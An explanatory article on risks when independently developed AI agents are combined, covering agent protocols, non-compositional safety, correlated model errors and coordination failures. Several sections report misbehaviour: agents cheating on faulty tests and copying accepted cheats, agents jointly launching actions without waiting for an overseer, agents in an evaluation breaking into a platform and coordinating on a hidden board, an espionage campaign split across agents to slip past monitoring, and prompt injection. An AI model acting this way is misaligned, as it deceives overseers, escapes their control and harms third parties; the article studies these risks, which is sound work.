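# Risks of combining independently developed AI agents with different information, privileges and tools

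## What a joint system of AI agents is made of

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal on someone's behalf by planning a step, carrying it out with its tools, looking at the result and planning again. Most of today's agents are built around a large language model. When the actions of two or more agents affect what the others know or do, the agents form a joint system. These agents increasingly come from different developers and serve different people or companies, so each has its own information, permissions and tools. Together they can do work that none of them could do alone, but the joint system can also fail while every agent works as its developer intended.

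### The agent and its principal

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions that the text requests. If the model outputs a request to search a mailbox, the harness runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) do not count a system without this loop as an agent. They call the software that supplies tools and memory the scaffold, but in everyday use "harness" covers both that software and the software that runs the loop.

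A tool is a function that the harness can run at the model's request, such as a web search or a bank transfer. Many tools work only with a credential, such as a password or an access token, which proves to an outside service that the caller may do what it asks. The right to read, change or commit something that lies behind the credential is called a privilege.

Because the model acts only through the harness, a developer can build limits into the harness that the model cannot override. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, describes an agent that fetches emails from a database holding every user's mail. The model requests emails, and code it cannot change restricts the query to one user's rows. Hylak's counterexample is a support assistant at Meta. By Hylak's reconstruction, its password-reset tool took both the account and the destination address from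 the conversation, so anyone could have the reset link for a stranger's account sent to their own address.

Limits of this kind matter because of prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. The model receives its instructions and that material as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably separates the two. The injected text can come from a web page, an invoice or a message from another agent.

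The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and need not be its developer. Reid and colleagues describe a growing market in which organisations without technical expertise buy finished agents from suppliers. Such an organisation is the principal of an agent it did not build.

### How agents reach each other

One agent can affect another by sending it a message. A tool that one agent calls may also be run by another agent, whose output then becomes the caller's input. Influence through shared files is easier to overlook. If one agent edits a calendar or a codebase and another reads it an hour later, the first has influenced the second even though neither addressed the other, and their principals may not realise that they have a joint system.

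Two open standards now cover much of the deliberate traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call tools. An MCP server is a program that offers functions to call, data to read and message templates. The application that contains the model, called the host, opens a separate connection to each server, passes on the model's requests and returns the results. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server receives only the context it needs. The host keeps the full conversation, isolates the servers from one another and controls whatever passes between them.

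Much of the responsibility for security therefore falls on the host's developer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification calls for the user's consent before a host exposes data or runs a tool, and warns developers not to trust a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. It also concedes that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level", so the developer has to build the consent screens and access controls. MCP does have an authorisation specification, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) lists stricter authorisation among the changes in the July release. A draft by Mohiuddin for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols, looks too sweeping today in stating that the MCP specification contains no normative security requirements, meaning none that a product must meet to comply. But rules about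 who may connect to a server don't determine what an agent may do with the data afterwards.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google published in April 2025, deals with agents that give work to other agents. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects:

- The agent card is a file, usually at a fixed web address, that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
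- The task is the unit of work. It has an identifier and passes through states such as "working", "input required" and "completed".
- Messages carry text, files or structured data between the two sides.
- The artifact is whatever the task produced.

A client sees the other agent's card, the task's progress and the result, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Ghumare expects most agents to use both A2A and MCP. One agent would delegate a job to another over A2A, and the second would call MCP servers to do it.

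The gaps in A2A mostly concern authority, and AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) lists them. An agent that lacks permission for a step can pause its task and ask for it, and the request can travel up a chain of agents until it reaches a human. But the protocol does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. A request also has no field that names the operation. The receiving agent has to infer what the caller wants from free text ("Restart payments-api in production"), which gives an automatic policy check nothing definite to test. When agents work across companies, somebody ordinarily has to register each agent with each partner in advance. AGNTCY has an interest in pointing out the gap because it is developing an identity service that would fill part of it, but it quotes the specification itself on the central points.

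Practical experience supports this. Engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, moved three specialist agents of their in-house assistant behind the A2A protocol. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, they report that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough provenance (the record of where data came from) for a second person to check an answer. They say they would still choose A2A again.

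### Information, privileges and tools

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) expect AI to rely increasingly on systems of independently developed agents with different information, privileges and tools.

An agent's information, or what it "knows", is everything in the text its model receives and everything the agent can look up, including the principal's instructions, stored memories, documents and earlier messages. Its privileges are the permissions it can exercise, and its tools are the functions it can call. An agent can have a tool without the privilege it requires, or the reverse. For example, if an agent has a payment tool but no valid credential, the bank will refuse its requests. An agent with a broad credential but no tool that uses it may look harmless for months, until someone installs such a tool.

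Davidson and colleagues trace these differences to privacy and organisational constraints. Most of the differences exist for good reasons and should not be treated as defects. One reason is confidentiality, since a company does not want its suppliers to learn its budget. Another is least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the permissions its job requires. Reid and colleagues point out that human organisations have long followed this rule, and that they also separate duties so that nobody can both initiate and approve a consequential action. A third reason is specialisation. A component with one narrow job is easier to build and check, and Hylak thinks several narrow agents may be safer than a single agent with access to everything. Hylak gives the example of a therapy agent, which should know a great deal about its user but should not be able to email a colleague.

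A hypothetical purchase shows how the differences combine. A firm wants 500 office chairs and will pay at most €100,000. Its procurement agent knows the budget and can sign orders. The supplier's sales agent knows that the supplier has 320 chairs in stock and will accept no less than €180 a chair. A payment agent, which a third company built and runs for the buyer, holds the credentials for the buyer's bank account but cannot see the contract.

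| Agent | Principal | Information | Privileges | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Buyer | Need for 500 chairs, €100,000 ceiling, the contract | Sign orders | Supplier search, order system |
| Sales agent | Supplier | 320 chairs in stock, €180 floor price, the contract | Quote prices, accept orders | Stock database, price list |
| Payment agent | Buyer | Payee, amount and order number of each request | Move money out of the buyer's account | Bank interface |

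The procurement agent reads the supplier's agent card, opens a task over A2A and asks for a quotation. The sales agent checks the stock database through an MCP server and replies. A deal is possible, since 500 chairs at the floor price cost €90,000, but neither agent can see the bargaining range. Once they agree, the procurement agent signs the order and sends a payee, an amount and an order number to the payment agent, which transfers the money.

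Each separation protects someone. A buyer who reveals their maximum price can expect to pay it, and splitting signing from paying is an ordinary precaution against fraud. But these protections also mean that no agent or person sees the whole transaction.

### What independent development adds

In the chair purchase, nobody can run all three agents together before launch, read all three sets of instructions and rewrite whichever cause trouble, as a single company could if it had built them all. Each developer has tested its own agent with partners it chose, so the full combination is first tested on a real order.

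The developers also cannot see each other's designs. The buyer cannot find out which model the sales agent runs on, what its instructions are, or whether the supplier has recently changed either. A2A is designed to keep these details hidden, because companies would be unlikely to connect their agents if doing so exposed how the agents work internally.

The agents also have no common owner. The buyer can switch off the procurement agent but not the sales agent. If the order goes wrong, the evidence is spread across three sets of logs. Reid and colleagues observe that organisations do not combine their logs, identity systems and monitoring by default. Davidson and colleagues doubt that a shared protocol can make up for the lack of a common owner. They argue that nobody can write a rule in advance for every situation or force other parties' agents to follow the rules that do exist.

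Agents can be more or less independent of each other. Agents from rival vendors may run on the same underlying model and share its weaknesses, and agents from a single company may have been built by teams that never spoke to each other.

### Three tiers of governance

How much the lack of an owner matters depends on what the parties have agreed. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

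Under **singular governance**, one organisation deploys every agent. It can inspect, restrict or stop any of them, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from. One example is a set of coding agents working on a private codebase.

Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept common rules and share infrastructure, such as a system for identifying agents, but each still runs its own agents. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), in its summary of the study, which has the same title, compares this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two regulators and two air traffic control systems, and is routine because a framework connects them. The summary also gives the example of a procurement agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent.

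In **open environments**, no authority oversees the agents. Distrust is the default, and an agent has to verify whatever it relies on. Participants may adopt voluntary standards and deal only with others who do the same, though the department notes that the infrastructure for this is not yet widely established.

The chair purchase could fall into any of the three. If the buyer, supplier and payment company were subsidiaries of one group that deployed all the agents, the group could govern the whole system. If they met on a marketplace with binding rules, the arrangement would be federated. If the procurement agent found the supplier through a web search, the purchase would take place in the open. The agents could be identical in all three cases, but who has the power to prevent or repair a failure would differ.

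### How common such systems are

Joint systems spanning more than one company were still uncommon in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups that supply agents, and found that organisations had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. Most agents either helped staff inside the company, where a person could review the output, or did narrow work for customers under strict limits. When several agents handled one customer query, they usually passed it along in a single hand-off with the full context attached. The main exceptions were coding agents that start helper agents for parts of a job, and office assistants that come into contact through shared documents and calendars. They thank ten people for these consultations, so the finding is an informed impression rather than a survey result. Eon's assistant is an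 example of deliberate connection, though one company governed the agents on both sides.

A2A, the standard that matters most for agents with different owners, is less widely adopted than MCP. Anthropic counted more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits in July 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year. Ghumare put A2A's supporters at more than 150 organisations in August, but Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), the industry body that now hosts both standards, reported 305 member organisations in October, though membership is weak evidence of use.

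Consumers have adopted agents faster. Instinct, a personal agent with its own phone number, mailbox and cloud computer, books travel, buys goods and cancels subscriptions for its users. According to Huxiu's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), an interview with the founder in a Chinese business outlet, the company raised $1 billion on September 28 at a valuation of $10 billion. Its user base was then growing by 10 to 11% a day, although new users still needed an invitation. ByteDance, Tencent and Manus have launched rival products. Bhatia (2026), in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, found Instinct extremely useful for email, flights and daily chores, but was uneasy about privacy. In late November, Al Bayan's *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* (2026) also asked whether the product was a clever assistant or a Trojan horse.

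These agents already talk to each other. Hylak collected posts from September in which one user had their Instinct agent ask their sister's agent for a Netflix code, and another had theirs contact their boyfriend's agent to plan a surprise. These anecdotes do not show how often this happens. They also fit the three tiers poorly, because the agents in both posts came from the same developer, which could in principle have tested them together, but served different principals with different secrets. Reid and colleagues exclude dealings between different consumers' agents from their analysis, so their framework does not directly cover the most visible joint systems of late 2026.

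## Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

A developer can test an agent thoroughly before releasing it, but the results carry over to a system of several agents only if safety is compositional, meaning that a system is safe whenever all its parts are. Safety is generally not compositional. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". The paper covers agents controlled by one organisation, which should be the easiest kind to combine. Agents may be able to do things together that none of them can do alone, and they may behave differently around other agents.

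### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

Suppose a company has one agent that can read payroll records and another that can send mail to outsiders. Neither can leak the payroll alone, because the first cannot contact outsiders and the second cannot read the records. But if the payroll agent can pass text to the mail agent, the two together can leak it.

We can explain what went wrong using sets of capabilities. A rule (S, T) means that once every capability in S is present, those in T become available too. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains A and everything added by applying the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

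The payroll case has three items, of which "leak payroll" is forbidden, and one rule:

({read payroll, send outside mail}, {leak payroll})

- Let A = {read payroll}. The rule also needs outside mail, so it does not apply, and cl(A) = A. The set is safe.
- Let B = {send outside mail}. The rule also needs payroll access, so cl(B) = B. This set is safe too.
- In A ∪ B both preconditions are present. The rule applies, and cl(A ∪ B) = {read payroll, send outside mail, leak payroll}. The combined set is unsafe.

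One such example is enough to prove that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe.

The failure depends on the rule having two preconditions. If every rule had only one, as in "whoever can edit the payroll can read it", anything reachable from A ∪ B would trace back through a chain of single steps to one starting item. That item belongs to A or to B, so the agent that holds it could have reached the same result alone. In symbols, cl(A ∪ B) = cl(A) ∪ cl(B), so if neither agent's closure contains a forbidden item, the combined closure doesn't either. Testing each agent separately would then be enough, but it isn't when rules have joint preconditions, however good the separate tests are.

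None of this mathematics is new. Logicians call such rules Horn clauses, and a computer can work out a closure in time roughly proportional to the total length of the rules. Engineers also know that two secure protocols can become insecure when connected, and contracts between software components exist partly to state what each component may assume about the others.

A capability can add more to a system that already has others, as the payroll case shows. Adding outside mail to a system with no capabilities extends the closure by one item, the mail itself. Adding it to a system with payroll access extends the closure by two, the mail and the leak. The size of the closure is therefore not submodular, meaning that the gains from added capabilities don't always diminish. A well-equipped system may still have much to gain from one more.

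A dangerous combination is minimal if every item in it is needed. This is easy to check by removing each item separately and recomputing the closure. If the danger disappears every time, the combination is minimal, because removing more items can never make new things reachable. Listing all the minimal dangerous combinations can be much harder because there may be so many. For example, if a forbidden outcome takes 20 steps and each step has its own pair of interchangeable tools, there are 2²⁰ minimal combinations, more than a million.

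Joint preconditions are common in agents' tasks. They appeared in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from ToolBench and TaskBench, two public benchmarks for agents that use tools. An automated rule did much of the labelling, and people checked about a tenth of the sample. Most joint preconditions are harmless; booking a flight, for example, requires both a date and a destination. Their high rate makes separate testing less trustworthy, but it does not measure how often combinations are dangerous.

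The closure contains everything agents could do if they pooled all they had, however unlikely they are to do it. In the payroll case, the leak needs a channel between the two agents, so cutting the channel makes the pair safe again. Calculating the closure also requires a complete list of capabilities and rules. A company that runs all its own agents might be able to draw one up, but companies whose agents communicate over A2A cannot, because the protocol hides each agent's tools from the other side.

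An adversary can misuse a combination of AI models that are each safe on their own, as Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt showed in 2024. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, the hacking group GTG-1002 later did this similarly with agents. It used Claude to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks and had other Claude agents carry them out. Anthropic's monitoring failed when the harmful work was spread out. A person planned that combination, so the incident is poor evidence that agents would form a harmful combination unprompted.

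### Agents that would each wait for approval

An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and shut it down. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents can each be corrigible alone but incorrigible as a group.

This work builds on the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The action is worth *u* to both the agent and the human, and switching off is worth 0. The agent doesn't know *u* but has a belief about its value. It counts as corrigible if it expects waiting to be worth at least as much as either alternative. When the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, because the human blocks the action exactly when *u* is negative.

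Real people make mistakes, so the model has the human approve the action with probability

e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1)

where a larger β stands for a more erratic human. Waiting now carries a risk. If the agent's belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

An unsure agent asks, while a sufficiently confident one no longer thinks the human's opinion worth having.

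Agrawal and colleagues then add a second agent. A firm is considering two advertising campaigns, and each agent controls one. A single marketing manager can stop either campaign unless its agent launches without asking. If both campaigns run, campaign 1 gets 40% of the budget and campaign 2 gets 60%, so their joint value is 0.4*u*₁ + 0.6*u*₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit for a single agent is 0.5, so both agents are just within it. The table gives the value each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

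| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps its campaign** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). Agent 2 likewise prefers waiting if agent 1 scraps its campaign, so each agent is corrigible by itself. If both wait, agent 1 expects 0.39 but could get 0.41 by launching, so it launches. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too. Agent 1 has no reason to go back, since it now expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting. Both agents end up bypassing the manager, and no other pair of choices is stable. By their own estimates, each would have done better if both had waited.

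Agent 1 launches campaign 1 without asking the manager because the manager, if asked, might run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. The shared budget also reduces agent 1's uncertainty. If campaign 2 is going to run anyway, launching campaign 1 only moves 40% of the budget from campaign 2 to campaign 1. Agent 1 expects to gain 0.38 from this, with a variance of only 0.32, so the limit σ²/2β falls from 0.5 to 0.16, well below the expected gain.

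Separate budgets would remove the problem, because the joint value would then be *u*₁ + *u*₂. The other campaign would add the same amount whatever agent 1 did, so it could not change what agent 1 preferred. Agrawal and colleagues prove that corrigibility composes in this case for any number of agents. They call the result knife-edge because even a slight departure from addition breaks it for agents close to their limit. But if each agent had expected 0.1 from its own campaign and −0.1 from the other's, then by the same formula both would still have preferred to ask, even after the other had launched.

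The proof covers idealised agents that calculate expected values, choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. It also assumes a single overseer, whereas independently developed agents often answer to different principals. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues give an example in which two nations' cyber-defence agents detect the same threat. If both wait for their governments, each side gets a payoff of 6, and if both act without waiting, each gets 3. Both outcomes are stable, even the worse one, because an agent that expects the other to act does better by acting too. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the result can depend on what each agent expects of the other, which no test of one agent alone would reveal.

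### How a cheat spreads

Experiments with language models suggest the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied cheating in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of visible tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write special code for the test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for instance by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that one input.

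When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. The system automatically accepted any code that passed the visible tests, including cheats. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

That jump has two causes. The first is a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence alone made 30 of 68 lone agents (44%) cheat. The second is the teammate's influence, which a later experiment isolates better because Vaid varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 44% of agents cheated when the record held no accepted cheat and 96% when it held one. Two other models reacted to the same change in the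 same direction: GPT-4.1's rate went up from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or they may simply learn from the record that a trick works. Both probably contribute. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the label matters, but copying remained common. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. Catching a violation evidently does not stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code would help.

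A single cheater could also influence a much larger group. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, planted one cheater in each network, and used no labels. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating did carry over to a new problem within one conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those that had started with an empty record. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

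Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings that the test was faulty, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% rather than 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat with no label, but 82% did after the same warning about a cheat the system had already accepted, so warnings need to come before approval.

These results come from programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The live teams consisted of copies of a single model, so the results do not show how agents from rival developers would influence each other. Nor do they establish that a few Claude agents would have kept a mixed team honest, because the ranking of models by how often they copy cheats may not be stable. Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates'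 cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. During a cybersecurity evaluation in the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and co-ordinated through a hidden message board. According to Anderson, one agent justified continuing the attack in its written reasoning because its peers were already doing it, and agents used exploits that others had shared. Anderson cautions that an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents there may have been unusually easy to persuade. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring for those evaluations.

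### When combination makes a system safer

The closure argument also implies that removing capabilities from a safe set never makes it unsafe, and that removing the right ones from an unsafe set makes it safe. If a company's single assistant could read the payroll and send outside mail, splitting it into two agents would reduce the danger, provided the company controlled what passed between them. Joint preconditions can prevent harm as well as enable it. In the chair purchase, if the bank required both the payment agent's request and an order signed by the procurement agent, neither agent could take the buyer's money alone.

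Several agents can also check each other's work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, cites an experiment by Ron and colleagues in which agents wrote several versions of the same program. Taking the majority answer of three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. The paper also cites Nogueira and colleagues, who found that combining different models helped less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

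Independence matters because a checker is of little use if it has the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in one case out of ten and a checker overlooks one mistake in ten. If these failures are unrelated, one case in a hundred ends in an undetected mistake. If the checker overlooks every mistake the agent makes, the figure is one in ten, and the check gives false reassurance. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical fraud-detection system of five specialised agents, all adapted from one underlying model. Fraudsters find wording that the model misreads, all five miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree.

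A standard formula puts a number on the loss. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten agents count as ten when ρ is 0 and as one when ρ is 1. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of 0.70 among copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on questions about common misconceptions. Ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. More copies would hardly help, since the formula can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 1.4. Part of the correlation came from the training that teaches models to give the answers people prefer. In one family of models, that step raised it from 0.56 to 0.80.

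### How different the agents really are

Agents from different developers should share fewer weaknesses than copies of one agent, which is an argument for independently developed systems. Begin and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.40 between pairs drawn from four different model families. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, which is better than ten copies of one agent but far short of ten independent agents.

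*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models and also found that using models from different vendors gives only limited independence. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. After adjustment for accuracy and other features, sharing a developer raised this rate by only about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard and 7 on another. Accurate models shared more of their errors than weak ones, even across companies. If that still holds, better models will make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones will be harder for another model to catch.

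*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher figures for forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations probably overstate the models' shared weakness, because when an unlikely event happens, sensible forecasters all err in the same direction even if they reasoned separately.

How much models differ also depends on the task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) compares the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models on several kinds of problem. On a molecule-design task, their scores were negatively correlated (−0.20 to −0.45), so one model tended to do well where another did badly. On a route-planning task, their scores were positively correlated (0.38 to 0.50). A pair of models that check each other well on one task may therefore do so poorly on another.

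Mixed teams can also lose accuracy when their members discuss the answer. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates that debating teams, however large, were worth at most 1.2 to 1.7 independent agents when built on one model family and 1.8 to 2.9 when they mixed three. But *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) finds that teams mixing two small models did worse than the better of the two single-model teams in six of eight comparisons. On one set of arithmetic problems, a team of Qwen agents scored 58.8%, and a team of half Qwen and half Llama scored 33.7%. These findings are compatible because a mixed team contains more independent opinions, but some of them are worse, and discussion can lead the stronger agents to give up correct answers.

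The evidence supports using different models for checking, and Anderson recommends monitoring an agent with a model from a different family. The evidence gives much less support to the assumption that models from different vendors always judge independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues for measuring how models behave and testing those measurements against the failures that matter. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that someone must repeat the measurement whenever a model is updated. This is hard to arrange in a system with several owners, because a supplier can replace the model behind its agent without telling the buyer.

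Using sources that differ more may reduce shared failures further. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) finds that a program written by a person and one written by a model were generally less likely to fail on the same input than two programs from the same source. Yet even very different checkers can share a mistake, because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out, they all judge the work against a specification that they did not write and cannot question. Unrelated models that applied Vaid's faulty test, for example, would all have accepted the cheat.

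## How agents that were never tested together misunderstand each other

Two agents can each follow their own conventions correctly and still fail because the conventions differ. Davidson and colleagues recorded a case in which two agents, both running on Grok 3, had to find a way through a maze when each could see only part of the map. The first agent gave coordinates with the row first but didn't say so, and the second assumed the column came first. They agreed that the start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), but this did not reveal the mismatch because those coordinates are the same in either order. When the first agent's map showed row 1, column 2 as open, the second took (1,2) to mean a cell that its own map showed as a wall. The first agent also reported that a cell it could not see was open, which made the confusion harder to untangle.

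The agents lacked grounding, the exchange by which two parties make sure they mean the same thing by their words. In the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 theory, people acknowledge, question and clarify until they understand each other well enough for their purpose. Grounding can fail without anyone noticing. According to *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), an apparent acceptance may hide a misunderstanding, and people readily take silence for agreement. Language models seem prone to this. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Shaikh and colleagues that models do less than humans to establish common ground and tend to presume it instead.

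### The Collaboration Gap study

The maze dialogue comes from an experiment with 32 models that Davidson and colleagues published in November 2025. Each maze was a 6×6 grid with walls in about 30% of the cells, and the solution took seven to nine steps on average. Each agent received a text map in which question marks hid half the cells, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents had to agree on every move and could make only one at a time, but they could talk in any format for up to 50 turns. Another model, GPT-4.1, then extracted the agreed route from the transcript. A program checked the route under many possible coordinate systems, so a pair rarely lost points just for using unusual notation.

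Each model first worked alone with the full map, and then alone with both half-maps. Comparing the two results shows how much harder the task becomes when a model has to piece the maze together. Next, two copies of the same model received one half-map each. Finally, some models worked with a different model as their partner. The drop in performance from one agent with both half-maps to two agents with one each is due to having to collaborate.

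The score measures progress towards the goal:

(a − b) / a

Here a is the length of the shortest route from start to goal, and b is the distance left to the goal from the last valid position. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75.

Half the models solved nearly every maze when working alone with the full map. About a third did clearly worse when given two half-maps instead. Almost every model did worse still when it had to work with a copy of itself, and some did far worse.

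| Model, working with its own copy | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |

GPT-5 was close to an exception. Errors in the grading software caused its few failures, and its performance dropped little even on 10×10 mazes. Claude Sonnet 4's score is probably too low, because its two copies sometimes explored separately and the software could not track them. The gap was especially wide for distilled models such as GPT-5 nano, which are trained to imitate a larger model at lower cost. Companies often choose distilled models for routine work, so the models most likely to encounter an unfamiliar agent may also be the worst at communicating with it.

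The first messages help explain the differences. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its notation, stating the starting position, asking for the missing cells and proposing what to do next. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map symbols and little else. Many small models never shared their maps and asked about cells only as they reached them.

Davidson and colleagues tested this impression on 53 pairings, with 50 dialogues from each. They scored grounding by giving a dialogue points when each agent confirmed the start and goal, shared its map and tried to merge the two maps, with extra points for merging early. Pairings with more grounding did better on the mazes (the correlation was 0.69). Planning more than three moves ahead also went with better maze scores, but only in well-grounded dialogues. They estimated that it added nothing with no grounding and 0.24 with full grounding. These are correlations,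 and capable models may be better at both grounding and mazes, although the analysis adjusts for model strength.

The instructions may also have widened the gap by telling the agents that the game was timed and that they should hurry. Agents working alone received the same instruction, but hurrying probably harms pairs more, because they need extra messages to check that they understand each other.

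### Why the first speaker matters

With the same models, maps and rules, o3 and GPT-4.1 mini did better as a pair when o3 spoke first. They scored 0.77 and solved 52% of the mazes in that order, compared with 0.62 and 31% when GPT-4.1 mini spoke first.

The likely reason is that the agents imitated each other. When GPT-4.1 mini opened with a loose description, o3 partly adopted that style. It still proposed coordinates, but it no longer tried to establish the whole map and planned only the next few moves. GPT-4.1 mini, in turn, adopted conventions that o3 had introduced.

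Two agents can do better together when the weaker model sends the first message. GPT-5 mini did far better than GPT-4.1 when each was paired with a copy of itself, but when the two worked together, they solved 54% of the mazes if GPT-4.1 went first and only 36% if GPT-5 mini did. The content of the first message probably matters more than the general ability of the model that writes it.

Davidson and colleagues used the effect of the opening message in a method they call relay inference, in which a strong model starts the conversation and a cheaper model replaces it after a few turns. The method suits a party that can choose its own agent but not the other side's. In the experiment, a single opening message from o3 greatly improved the results of two weak models. The message could not have contained the solution, because o3 had only half the map. It set the notation, and the weak models mostly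 had to follow it.

When two weak models began and o3 replaced one of them, o3 helped less the longer the weak models had already talked. Davidson and colleagues suspect imitation again, since o3 inherited a conversation full of vague messages. Another possible explanation is that a move counted as soon as both agents agreed to it, and a step into a wall ended the game, so o3 could not undo earlier mistakes, just as an agent that takes over later cannot undo a signed order.

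Mixed pairs usually did no better than the stronger model did with its own copy, and a few did worse than either model did with its own copy. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.36 and 0.39 with their own copies but 0.32 or 0.28 together, depending on which model opened, though these differences are small. But Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.86 together when Gemini opened, higher than either scored with its own copy.

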